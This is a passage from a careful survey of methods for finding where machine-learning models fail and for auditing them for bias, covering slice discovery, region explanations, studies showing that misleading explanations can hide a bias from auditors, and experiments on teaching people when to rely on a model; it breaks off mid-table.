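*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tool that generates questions, collects those a language model gets wrong, and groups them into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86), which the paper treats as evidence that the number of clusters measures how varied a model's failures are. This is weak evidence, because a clustering algorithm may well find more clusters when it has more errors to sort, even if the errors follow no pattern. The correlation also doesn't show that the clusters correspond to real weaknesses. Testing that would require describing a cluster, writing new questions that fit the description,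 and comparing the model's error rate on them with its usual rate.

*FailureAtlas* (2025) comes closer to this for models that turn text into images. It builds prompts out of simple concepts and looks for the smallest combinations that make the model fail. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, gave both the background and a clock the right colours only 57 percent of the time, and about half of its pictures of a person bending down were wrong. The description of each group is exact because it consists of the words in the prompt, and a developer can check it by generating as many new cases as needed. But the search counted 247,430 of the 439,467 combinations it tried on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as failures, far more than anyone could read.

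*Where RL Breaks* (2026) looks for phrases in a language model's own reasoning, such as "let's recheck", that tend to appear in wrong answers. It keeps phrases that occur at least 20 times and in at least 0.1 percent of answers, and ranks them by the accuracy of the answers that contain them. The paper states clearly that the phrases are only associated with wrong answers. A model may write "let's recheck" because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case removing the phrase would not fix the error.

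The phrases help to locate failures, but they appear only after the model has started to answer, so they do not define a region of the inputs. As in a search through thousands of slices, some phrases will also land at the bottom of a long ranking by chance. If answers with a certain phrase are right 70 percent of the time, the accuracy measured on a sample of 20 will typically be off by about 10 points.

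Programs can also write the descriptions, but their descriptions need at least as much checking as those written by people. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic descriptions of image slices were often nonsensical. *GH-ESD* (2025), which starts from a list of automatically generated hypotheses about a vision model, warns that the list may be incomplete, and that statistics may not reveal a failure if the test data contain too few examples of it. A developer who finds no weak slices has therefore learned only about the groups that the data and hypotheses cover.

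### What working developers have tried

The 15 participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues were students, and studies with practitioners have so far addressed easier questions. *HiBug2* (2025) introduces a tool for debugging image classifiers and tests it with four people who work in machine learning and computer vision. They compared the tool's slices with an older version's on photos of bear species. All four preferred the new tool on every criterion, including how coherent the slices were and how useful they seemed for improving the model.

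But the test did not check whether the participants' conclusions about the model were true, and asking for preferences is a poor substitute for checking accuracy. The students found PlaneSpot's slices significantly easier to describe than random errors, yet their hypotheses about the slices were not significantly more accurate.

*VISLIX* (2025), which describes a tool for checking vision models, lists what such a tool should offer experts: descriptions of slices in sentences, a way to correct those descriptions, and a way to define their own slices and see at once how well the model does on them. Some of Johnson's students wanted similar features. Several asked to see more than 20 photos, and one wanted to retrieve other images from the dataset to check a hypothesis while still writing it.

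Yang and colleagues observed only one person doing this, a researcher studying how closely language models agree with people from different backgrounds about what is socially acceptable. The researcher first asked for texts related to gender, but many of the results merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher then realised that the relevant texts were about imbalances of power. SemSlicer produced three new slices in seven minutes, and the researcher agreed with most of its selections.

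In texts about age-related power imbalances, the language model agreed most with millennials and much less with people over 40. The researcher had not seen this pattern in the full dataset and found it after looking through several slices and changing their definitions, so it needs to be tested on new texts and new participants before anyone relies on it.

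## Auditing a model with region explanations

A search for weak slices can miss discrimination because it compares the model's outputs with recorded outcomes. If those outcomes reflect past discrimination, a model that reproduces them will look accurate. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the model would treat the same people differently if their race, sex or another legally protected feature were different. Region explanations can show the auditor where to look, but the auditor has to query the model itself to find out.

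### Four steps for an audit

1. Put the protected feature in the outer conditions of the explanation, so that each group has its own block of rules.
2. Compare the inner rules between groups.
3. Look for other features that could stand in for the protected one, as a zip code can for race.
4. Query the model. Change only the protected feature in real records, run them again and count the outputs that change.

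An auditor using MUSE can name race or sex as a feature of interest to get a block for each group. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of a judge who asks how a model treats defendants of different races and genders. MUSE can still leave a group out, because its score does not require a block for every group. The auditor can avoid this by running MUSE separately on each group's records.

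The auditor, rather than the company that owns the model, should choose the features. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that an organisation can pick whichever explanation suits it.

In a bail model that Lakkaraju and Bastani built for an experiment, the inner rules differed by race. The rules for defendants who were not African American used previous felonies and convictions, while those for African American defendants used rent, education and whether the person lived with a partner. The model classified a man in the latter group as "risky" if he did not pay rent.

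Smaller differences between the men's and women's rules may only be differences in wording. To check, the auditor can apply the men's rules to the women's records. If these rules match the model's outputs as well as the women's own rules do, the model probably treats both groups alike.

To look for stand-ins for a protected feature such as race, the auditor can train a simple model to predict it from the other features. If the simple model predicts race well, the audited model could treat races differently without receiving race as an input. The audited model could also use race directly while its explanation includes only the stand-ins. Querying the audited model helps to distinguish these two cases.

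### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone who has defaulted on a loan and women with low savings. The lender gives the auditor an explanation that does not mention sex. According to its rules, the model rejects people who have defaulted and people with low savings who work part time.

The auditor has the records of 1,000 past applicants. The model and the explanation can differ only on the 200 who have low savings and no default:

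| Applicants with low savings and no default | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 | 120 |
| Work part time | 75 | 10 |
| Model rejects | 80 | 0 |
| Explanation rejects | 75 | 10 |
| Model rejects after the auditor changes their sex | 0 | 120 |
| Explanation rejects after the same change | 75 | 10 |

The explanation fails to match the model's decision for five women and ten men out of 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 98.5 percent. According to the explanation, changing an applicant's sex would never change the decision. But when the auditor changes only the sex in all 1,000 records, 200 of the model's decisions change. The model approves 80 women it had rejected, now recorded as men, and rejects 120 men it had approved, now recorded as women.

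The auditor can run the same test on part-time work. The explanation predicts 200 changes, but the model's outputs stay the same, so the model does not use part-time work.

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of a fairness tool for hiring, calls the share of outputs that change "what-if fairness". In this example it is 20 percent. If no outputs had changed, the true share among similar applicants could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, because a sample of 1,000 records can miss a rare effect.

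A model can also pass this test and still treat the groups very differently. If the lender replaced its model with the explanation, changing an applicant's sex would have no effect, but the new model would still reject 75 of the 80 women and only 10 of the 120 men. The auditor therefore also has to compare actual decisions between groups and check whether part-time work helps predict who will repay. If the model doesn't use sex as an input, the auditor can't run the test and has to rely on these comparisons alone.

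Changing one feature can also create unlikely records, such as a man who has taken maternity leave, and the model's outputs for these may mean little. A more ambitious test would estimate what the applicant's whole record, including job and income, would look like if they had been born a different sex. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, consider this impractical because it requires strong causal assumptions. Changing one feature avoids those assumptions but measures only the model's direct use of that feature.

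### Why perfect fidelity can hide a feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can name the wrong feature. Their proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data. The model is allowed to use x₁ but not x₂.

- The model outputs 1 if x₂ is at least 0, and otherwise 0.
- The explanation outputs 1 if x₁ is at least 0, and otherwise 0.

Whenever one condition holds, so does the other, so the explanation matches the model in every case, even though the model uses only the forbidden feature and the explanation mentions only the permitted one. Collecting more data does not help, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every new case too. The auditor has to construct a case in which they differ, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the model outputs 0 and the explanation outputs 1.

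Real features rarely match perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. If the best explanation disagrees with the model in a share L of cases, some explanation without the forbidden feature disagrees in at most

L + 2R + A

of them. R is the share of cases in which the best model without the forbidden feature differs from the original. A is the fidelity lost by also keeping that feature out of the rules that explain this second model. If L and R are both 1 percent and A is 0.5 percent, an explanation that never mentions race can still have a fidelity of at least 96.5 percent.

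When the other features predict race well, R is small and high fidelity gives an auditor almost no information about whether the model uses race. Measuring fidelity separately in each region can reveal some of the mismatch, but not when the features always agree.

### How law students judged a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students to test whether such explanations mislead people. Sixteen said they knew bail decisions in depth, and the other 31 had some familiarity with them. The students first marked which of 37 defendant features a bail model should use and which it should leave out. They most wanted to leave out race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

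The researchers then built the bail model described above, which used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. It predicted correctly for 83 percent of defendants in a test set. They prepared three explanations of it, two of which left out race and gender. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one explanation, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

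| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | shown | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | shown | shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | absent | shown | 98.2% | 88% |

The paper does not give the group sizes, and no way of dividing 41 students produces all four percentages. The closest fit is groups of 11, 10, 10 and either 8 or 9. With those sizes, 2 of 21 students trusted the model when they could see race and gender, compared with about four in five when they could not. If seeing race and gender made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 studies, so the main result is convincing even with small groups.

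The finer comparisons are much less certain. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that trust rose from 70 to 88 percent because the explanation included features the students wanted, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also report that one explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. That figure depends on the single student who trusted the model after seeing its rules, and if two had, the ratio would have been about half as large.

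More seriously, the study had no fair model for comparison. The students' written reasons suggest that they mostly looked for race and gender, which they had just helped identify as features to leave out. A student who rejected every model whose rules mentioned race would have been right each time. But an auditor who follows the steps above will see race in the outer conditions even when a model treats all races alike. The study cannot show whether students would notice that the inner rules were the same for every race.

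The six remaining students used MUSE to explore different explanations of the model, and only one of them trusted the model. That is much closer to the result for students who saw the model itself than to the results for the misleading explanations. It supports letting auditors ask their own questions, though with only six students, the true share who would trust the model could be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 60 percent.

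Law students are a reasonable choice for judging which features a bail decision should use, but they are not practising judges or auditors. A professional auditor might have asked about stand-ins or requested access to the model, neither of which the 41 students in the main study could do.

Larger studies with non-experts support the main finding. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran several studies with 818 people, using charts that explain single predictions. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias. Redesigning the charts to make the bias less noticeable raised trust slightly, although the model was just as biased.

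Extra information can hide bias too, even when all of it is accurate. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 crowd workers a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. With only basic information, 12 of 28 workers mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer did so when the researchers added accuracy figures, charts and profiles of similar candidates.

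None of the 83 participants fully identified what the model used, which is not surprising because each saw only eight candidates. But querying the model once with a candidate's race changed could have exposed the rule. The profiles also gave similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them. This helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail, so an auditor should always ask for the predictions.

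### Comparing what each group would have to change

Even if a model rejects men and women equally often, the rejected women may have to change much more than the rejected men to be approved. Auditors can look for this with recourse summaries, which list what each group would have to change. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* presents a successor to MUSE, called AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), that produces them. For example, a loan manager could ask for separate rules for foreign workers and other applicants.

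Its developers, Rawal and Lakkaraju, tested whether people could spot a racial bias with AReS. The comparison group saw averages of the advice for individuals. The first test had 21 participants, one of whom the researchers excluded, and 36 more people took part in tests of two other models. The main text does not give their backgrounds. The published percentages fit these counts:

| Biased model | People per group | Noticed a bias: AReS / averages | Described it correctly: AReS / averages |
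|---|---|---|---|
| Set of rules | 10 | 9 / 2 | 7 / 0 |
| Neural network | 9 | 8 / 4 | 5 / 1 |
| Logistic regression | 9 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 4 |

AReS had its biggest advantage on a model that the researchers had written in the same format as AReS's explanations. With logistic regression, a simple model for which individual advice can be exact, the two groups noticed the bias equally often. For the other two models, the individual advice relied on LIME's approximations, so poor advice in the comparison group may account for some of AReS's advantage.

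As in the study of law students, every model was biased, so a participant who always answered "biased" would have scored 100 percent for noticing. Correct descriptions of the bias are better evidence, and a later study shows how far the two measures can differ. In *GLOBE-CE* (2023), Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni compare AReS with their own faster method. They recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning and analysed the answers of 16, excluding the others mostly because they had failed a comprehension check.

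The first model rejected more women than men, but the rejected men had to do more, on average, to get approved. Getting a job and property took 3 units of effort for women and 2 for men, but only about a tenth of the rejected women needed to do this, compared with nine tenths of the rejected men. If everyone else needed only healthcare, which took 1 unit, the average was 1.2 for women and 1.9 for men. Anyone who compared the rules without knowing how many people each one applied to would think that women had to do more.

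Seven of the eight people who used AReS reported a bias in what the groups had to change, but none described it correctly. With GLOBE-CE, which showed how many people each change applied to, seven of eight reported a bias and all seven described it correctly. On a second model, nobody described the bias correctly with AReS, and four people did with GLOBE-CE. The first result is probably due more to the missing counts than to the methods, so an auditor who uses AReS should ask how many people each rule applies to.

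FACTS, a method by Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, finds common groups among people with an unfavourable result, then tests the same changes on the men and women in each group. In one model trained on census data, one such group was married office clerks who worked full time. Moving to an executive job with overtime changed the result for 72 percent of the men in this group, but no change worked for 70 percent or more of the women.

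However, the finding can depend on the choice of fairness measure. One group of unmarried white people in their forties ranked as the most unfair, with an infinite score for bias against men. The score was based on how much effort a change had to take to work for at least 70 percent of the men or women in the group. Getting married worked for 70.49 percent of the women, but no change worked for 70 percent of the men. By a simpler measure, the share of people whom changes could help, the gap between men and women was only 11 percentage points.

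The 70.49 percent figure matches 43 of 61 women. If the change had failed for one more woman, neither sex would have reached the threshold and the top-ranked finding would have disappeared. Kavouras and colleagues see such disagreements as evidence that different measures capture different problems. That may be true, but an auditor should choose the measure and threshold before seeing the results.

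Newer methods produce better summaries. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) lets the auditor choose the features that divide people into groups, then gives each group one change intended to reverse the model's decision. In *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, GLANCE's changes worked for far more people than those from AReS.

*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method called SOGAR. Lower-cost changes tend to fail more often, so SOGAR finds every summary of a limited size that no other summary beats on both cost and success. For a model trained on census data, it found 4,142 such summaries. Women fared worse than men in 96.4 percent of them, on a score that combines cost and failure. The summaries all describe the same model and people, so they are not independent confirmations,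 but they do show that the finding does not depend on one arbitrary balance between cost and success.

A much simpler comparison of men's and women's results reveals the same bias. Chatzis and colleagues report a ratio of 0.64 between the sexes, below the 0.8 threshold that auditors often use as a warning sign. But they divided the rates of unfavourable results, 55.1 percent for men and 86.5 percent for women. The usual test divides the rates of favourable results, 13.5 percent for women and 44.9 percent for men, which gives 0.30, a much larger disparity. An auditor should start with these rates and then use a recourse summary to find out what explains them.

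Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can hide a real bias, especially against small groups, or report one that does not exist. They recommend running it several times with different settings and treating the results as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

### Recent studies of people in the auditor's role

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, people audited AI systems, but few of the participants do this for a living. For *WeAudit* (2025), 45 students audited generative AI, and ten industry practitioners then reviewed their reports. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes interviews with four practitioners and a study of 71 auditors, most of whom had never tried to provoke failures in an AI system before. Both papers concern generative AI rather than models that use tabular data, so they offer little guidance on region explanations.

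In a more relevant study, Verheyden and colleagues worked with human resources staff to develop a dashboard that shows how a job-matching system treats groups such as women aged 18 to 33. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers used it to find the group that fared worst on a feature of their choice. Forty-two of the 70 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, often naming a feature such as gender instead of a group such as women.

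The employees did no better than the job seekers. People who understood the fairness measures were no more likely to succeed, but people who spent longer on the task were. This makes sense because the dashboard displayed the worst scores prominently, and it means a correct answer is weak evidence that someone understands the problem. People already familiar with such measures felt more confident, but their understanding was hardly better.

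One page of the dashboard showed how the features were related, and the researchers built it to help people find stand-ins that might explain a bias. Only ten of the 70 participants used it for that task, so auditors may need explicit instructions to check for stand-ins.

Two other studies test different ways of displaying bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, uses bars that show how much each feature adds to a model's bias and in which direction. The researchers could not access the real model, so they generated the bars from random numbers. The study can therefore show how people respond to such a display, but not whether real explanations would reveal a real bias. In a small study of hate-speech filters, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports that people detected bias better when they saw how much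 each word mattered but not in which direction.

### The case for interpretable models instead

If explanations can mislead auditors this easily, it may be better not to use black-box models for important decisions at all, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She argued that an explanation with less than perfect fidelity is wrong about some people, and that a simple explanation that was always right could replace the model. She also argued that complex models often predict little better than simple ones when the data are tables of meaningful features, such as criminal records.

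The study of law students supports this argument. The "black box" was a short set of rules, and almost every student who read those rules rejected the model, so they needed only access to the model and no explanation of it.

People usually defend complex models as more accurate. Lakkaraju and Bastani write that deep neural networks typically outperform interpretable models, and Kaufman and colleagues add that simple models often miss complicated interactions. This is a strong argument for using complex models on images and text. For bail or credit decisions, a developer should have to train a good interpretable model on the same data and report the difference in accuracy. If the difference is negligible, there is little reason to accept a model that nobody can interpret.

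Another reply to Rudin's argument is that auditors rarely choose the model. A company may already be using one it bought from a vendor, and the auditor has to assess that model. The argument applies mainly to the people who build and buy models, although an auditor can recommend a replacement.

An interpretable model can also discriminate through features that correlate with race or gender. If a court replaced the biased bail model with the explanation that 88 percent of the students trusted, the new model would be easy to read and would not include race or gender. But it would give 98.2 percent of defendants the same label as the old model, so an auditor would still have to compare its decisions between groups.

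## Whether people who use a model's advice judge better

Doctors, judges and fraud analysts who use a model have to decide in each case whether to follow it. An explanation helps them if they make better decisions with it than without it. Researchers often measure instead whether people read the explanation correctly or can predict the model's output, which are both easier to measure.

A person can apply an explanation correctly and still be wrong about what the model will output or whether that output is right. Suppose a doctor applies a set of rules correctly for 95 of 100 patients, and the rules give the same answer as a yes-or-no model for 80 percent of patients. If the doctor's mistakes are independent of the rules' errors, the doctor will predict the model's output correctly for about 77 patients (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, since a mistake sometimes cancels an error). Even predicting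 every output correctly would not show whether a patient is ill. The doctor can usually see the model's output anyway, and needs to know whether it is right.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argue that people rarely have to predict a model's output in real work. They cite an earlier experiment in which success at predicting the model did not show whether explanations would help with the real task. Their argument is convincing for a fraud analyst, who can already see the model's score, but weaker for an auditor, who may want to know how a model will treat a type of applicant before approving the model.

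### Reading the rules correctly

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE with people in three small studies, using explanations of their neural network for depression. In the first, they gave each of 33 participants an explanation in one of three rule formats and asked five questions. One question described a 65-year-old woman and asked whether the participant could be sure she was healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true.

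In the second study, 11 participants answered the same five questions, but for each one they saw a MUSE explanation built around the features in that question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, fitted to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Bayesian Decision Lists | 83.7% | 368.5 |

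The differences in accuracy are small. If the 33 participants formed three equal groups, each group gave 55 answers, and the percentages correspond to about 52, 49 and 46 correct answers. MUSE's lead over Interpretable Decision Sets would then be about three answers, which could easily be chance. The differences in time are larger, but the researchers do not report how much the times varied between participants.

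The fitted explanations halved the time again, which is a reason to let people choose the features. But the researchers chose the features for them. A doctor at work would have to know which features to ask about and then wait for the new explanation.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers marked the answers against the printed rules, not the network. An answer could count as correct even if the network would have labelled the patient differently. Because the rules have a fidelity of about 80 percent, this must happen fairly often. A participant who replied that nobody could be sure, because the rules only approximate the network, would probably have been marked wrong.

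The participants made no decision about a patient, and their answers were not marked against the true diagnoses. Lakkaraju and colleagues nevertheless write that the questions closely mimic real decisions by doctors and judges. They do not report whether any participant had medical, legal or technical training. The study shows that people can read MUSE's rules, which is necessary but far from sufficient for the rules to be useful.

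In the third study, a survey, all 12 participants said they would rather use MUSE than LIME to answer questions of this kind. The researchers had intended to compare the two methods on accuracy and time, but found in early trials that the questions were almost impossible to answer with LIME's separate local explanations. LIME was not designed for this task, so the unanimous preference is unsurprising.

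### Predicting the model

In a study by Chowdhury and colleagues, ten students predicted a model's labels somewhat better with MUSE's rules than with E-Map's weights, but the study had no condition without an explanation. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that included one. It tested counterfactual explanations, which are closely related to region explanations and describe how a case would have to differ for the model's output to change.

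A point counterfactual describes a single altered case. For example, the model might have valued a house €50,000 lower if its living area had been 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as 90 to 100 square metres for living area. Together the ranges form a box, so the explanation describes a small region, but the method still computes it for one house at a time. In the experiment, each range covered a tenth of the feature's full range.

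The researchers recruited 236 crowd workers and randomly gave them point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation. The workers estimated house prices from ten features, using artificial data based on the Dutch housing market. The experiment had three parts:

1. In 20 rounds, workers saw a house, the model's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Workers with intervals came closer to it than workers with no explanation.
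2. In 20 more rounds, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and the model's price. The groups did not differ significantly on either.
3. In the last 30 rounds, they chose whether to use the model's price or their own. Workers with intervals chose the model more often than workers with no explanation, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

The first result measures how close workers came to the true price, which reflects the quality of their decisions. Röber and colleagues treat it as evidence that intervals help people understand the model, but workers could have improved by staying closer to the model's price without learning how the model worked. The second part tested more directly whether they had learned this and found no benefit.

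They also describe intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations, which their data do not show. On a standardised scale, errors in the first part were about 0.16 lower with intervals than with no explanation, 0.12 lower with points and 0.10 lower with importance scores. Only the reduction with intervals was statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

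The third part concerns appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Workers tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates, so choosing the model more often was probably sensible. But the researchers used only one model and did not vary its accuracy. Intervals would be harmful if they also made people rely more on a bad model.

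### Warning people where the model is weak

Another approach is to tell people where a model often fails, without explaining how it decides. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 crowd workers. Each worker either judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, identified the landscape in satellite images, or identified birds in photographs. In each task, a third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and the warnings.

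The researchers simulated the AI, which let them fix how often it was right. Every worker judged 30 cases:

| | Main group | First weak group | Second weak group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| AI accuracy | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Reviews | all kinds | under 50 words | more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | all kinds | clouds and glaciers | meadows and golf courses |
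| Birds | all kinds | cactus wrens and house wrens | red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

When a case from a weak group appeared, workers in the third condition also saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

Workers with the AI and the warnings outperformed unaided workers by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 points on birds, though the bird result was only just significant (p = 0.048). The two groups did not differ on satellite images, probably because unaided workers were already right about 90 percent of the time.

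These comparisons combine the effect of the warnings with that of the AI's advice. Comparing the two groups that saw the AI's answers isolates the effect of the warnings. Those groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, though with about 25 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### How a warning can improve decisions

Cabrera and colleagues identify two ways warnings could help. The more obvious is that people override the AI where it is weak. This happened with the woodpeckers, where workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse than workers with no AI, and the warnings reversed this drop in accuracy. In the other five weak groups, however, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions.

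The second way is that people rely more on the AI everywhere else. If a worker knows that most errors fall into two groups, an error there is less reason to distrust the AI on other cases. On reviews in the main group, the AI's advice raised accuracy by about 14 points without warnings and 21 points with them. The 7-point difference fits this idea but could be due to chance. Cabrera and colleagues call this the more consistent of the two effects, which is plausible but not established.

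A person who knows that a model is unreliable on a case still has to find the right answer. If the AI misidentifies a bird and there are ten possible species, nine remain. The warnings narrowed the choice by naming the two species that the AI confused, but this helps only people who can tell those two apart. Workers could apparently tell the woodpeckers apart, whose names describe their markings, but perhaps not the wrens.

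The reviews are a more surprising case because there were only two possible answers, so when the AI was right about one time in five, the opposite answer was right about four times in five. A worker who followed the AI on the main group and reversed its answers in both weak groups would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87 percent. Workers with warnings averaged roughly 70 percent, less than the 73 percent they would have got by always following the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suspect the warnings did not make clear whether to override the AI. A warning such as "for very short reviews, the opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better, though they did not test one.

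In two ways, the experiment made the warnings easier to use than they would be in practice. The warnings were true by design, whereas about half of the groups that Johnson and colleagues' students described as weak were not. The screen also showed each warning when it applied, so workers did not have to recognise which cases belonged to a weak group.

The researchers also told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90 percent accurate, but it was 73 percent accurate on the 30 cases. They argue that this does not affect the comparison because both groups received the same figure, but only one group also received warnings that partly corrected it. Any benefit from the warnings could therefore come partly from correcting a false claim that an honest developer would not have made.

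Workers with warnings did not rate the AI as more helpful or trustworthy than workers without them did. But their accuracy rose during the task, by about 0.6 points with each review and 0.3 points with each bird, while the other groups showed no significant improvement. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people may need some practice before warnings help them.

### Teaching people when to rely on the model

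Another option is to teach people about a model's strengths and weaknesses before they start work. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried this with 150 crowd workers who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on the others.

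Fifty workers practised on nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two related examples and a list of typical words, then wrote their own rule about when to trust the AI. Half worked out the right rules, for example that the AI was good at questions about musicians. Others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant.

In the test that followed, the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. Workers with the right rules averaged 63, and the other taught workers averaged 54. Knowing the regions may have caused this difference, or more careful workers may be better at both finding rules and answering questions. Overall, the taught workers averaged 58, the same as untaught workers. But the untaught workers had an advantage because they could see the AI's answers during the test, while the taught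 workers could only press a button to use the AI's answer without seeing it.

Many workers did not apply the rules they had learned. Someone who handed over only questions on topics where the AI was always right would have scored close to 100 on those questions. Workers who had learned the right rules scored 53 on the questions they handed over, only slightly better than the 47 the AI scored on the whole test.

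Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore generated the rules for people automatically. Their method, IntegrAI, first records how well people do alone and when they choose to use a real model's answers. It then searches for regions of similar cases where people would gain most by changing that choice.

This can lead to different advice than a search for weak slices would. Suppose a model is right in 80 percent of all cases but in only 60 percent of those in one region. A slice search would flag the region as weak. But if people working alone are right in only 50 percent of the cases there, they should still follow the model. Anyone advising people on when to rely on a model needs to know how accurate both the people and the model are.

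IntegrAI's regions are clusters of embeddings, so a language model has to describe them in words. The program gives it 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, then looks for cases outside the region that resemble the description and cases inside that do not. It adds these to the examples and asks for a better description. For one region, the first description mentioned highways at night but not that the roads were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After two rounds of corrections, the description referred to "a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

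In the first experiment, crowd workers looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Some workers took lessons in which they tried an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw a description of the region, the accuracy of people and the AI there, and advice on whether to use the AI. Others saw the advice only while they worked. These are the average accuracies:

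| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, with advice during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, with lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). Workers also answered faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. This is some of the best evidence that teaching people about regions can improve their decisions, because it comes from a real model and the researchers measured how often workers answered correctly.

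It is less clear that the region descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples chosen with Domino, the clustering method for image slices, and were told whether each answer was right, but received no descriptions. This group reached 80.4 percent, which was not significantly better than the group without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that their lessons helped by more than practice alone. But the difference of 2.2 points between the two kinds of lesson could be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of more than a point.

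All the workers, including those without lessons, also saw a card showing the AI's accuracy on several groups of images. The AI was right on 90 percent of images with more than five traffic lights, 62 percent of those with one to four, and 86 percent of those with none. Workers could hardly use these figures, because they had to know whether an image contained a traffic light before they could tell which figure applied. A warning about a region is useful only if people can recognise the region without already knowing the answer.

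The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was little to teach because the AI was so much more accurate than people, and that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty when it did not know the answer. Workers who saw only the advice during the task scored about 5 points lower than those without it and took 6 seconds longer per question, although the difference in accuracy was not significant after correction (p = 0.10).

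Advice during the task did not help people who had already taken the traffic-light lessons either. Those who got both the lessons and the advice pressed the button to use the AI's answer for 67 percent of images, compared with 26 percent for those who got only the lessons, but their accuracy was no higher. Counting only how often people followed the AI would not have shown that the advice did not make them more accurate.

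### Evidence from fraud analysts

All the experiments on region explanations have used crowd workers, students or people of unknown background. No published experiment appears to have given these explanations to practising specialists and measured whether their decisions improved. Lakkaraju and Bastani's study of law students comes close, but the students judged whether to deploy a model, not what to do in individual cases. Studies with practising specialists have tested other kinds of explanation, mostly scores for the features that influenced a single prediction.

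The study by Amarasinghe and colleagues is one of the most careful. Three professional fraud analysts, the partner company's entire team, reviewed real orders from an online shop. They could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 orders under each of seven conditions. They worked first with the order details alone, then with the model's risk score, and finally with the score and each of five kinds of explanation in turn. Each explanation listed six features. Three kinds came from well-known methods, one consisted of random features, and one used features that were obviously irrelevant, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

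The main measure of success was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. A missed fraud on a $100 order counted as a $300 loss, because it can attract more fraud and lead to penalties. A genuine $100 order that an analyst blocked counted as an $80 loss, because the customer might give up on the order or never return.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per order |
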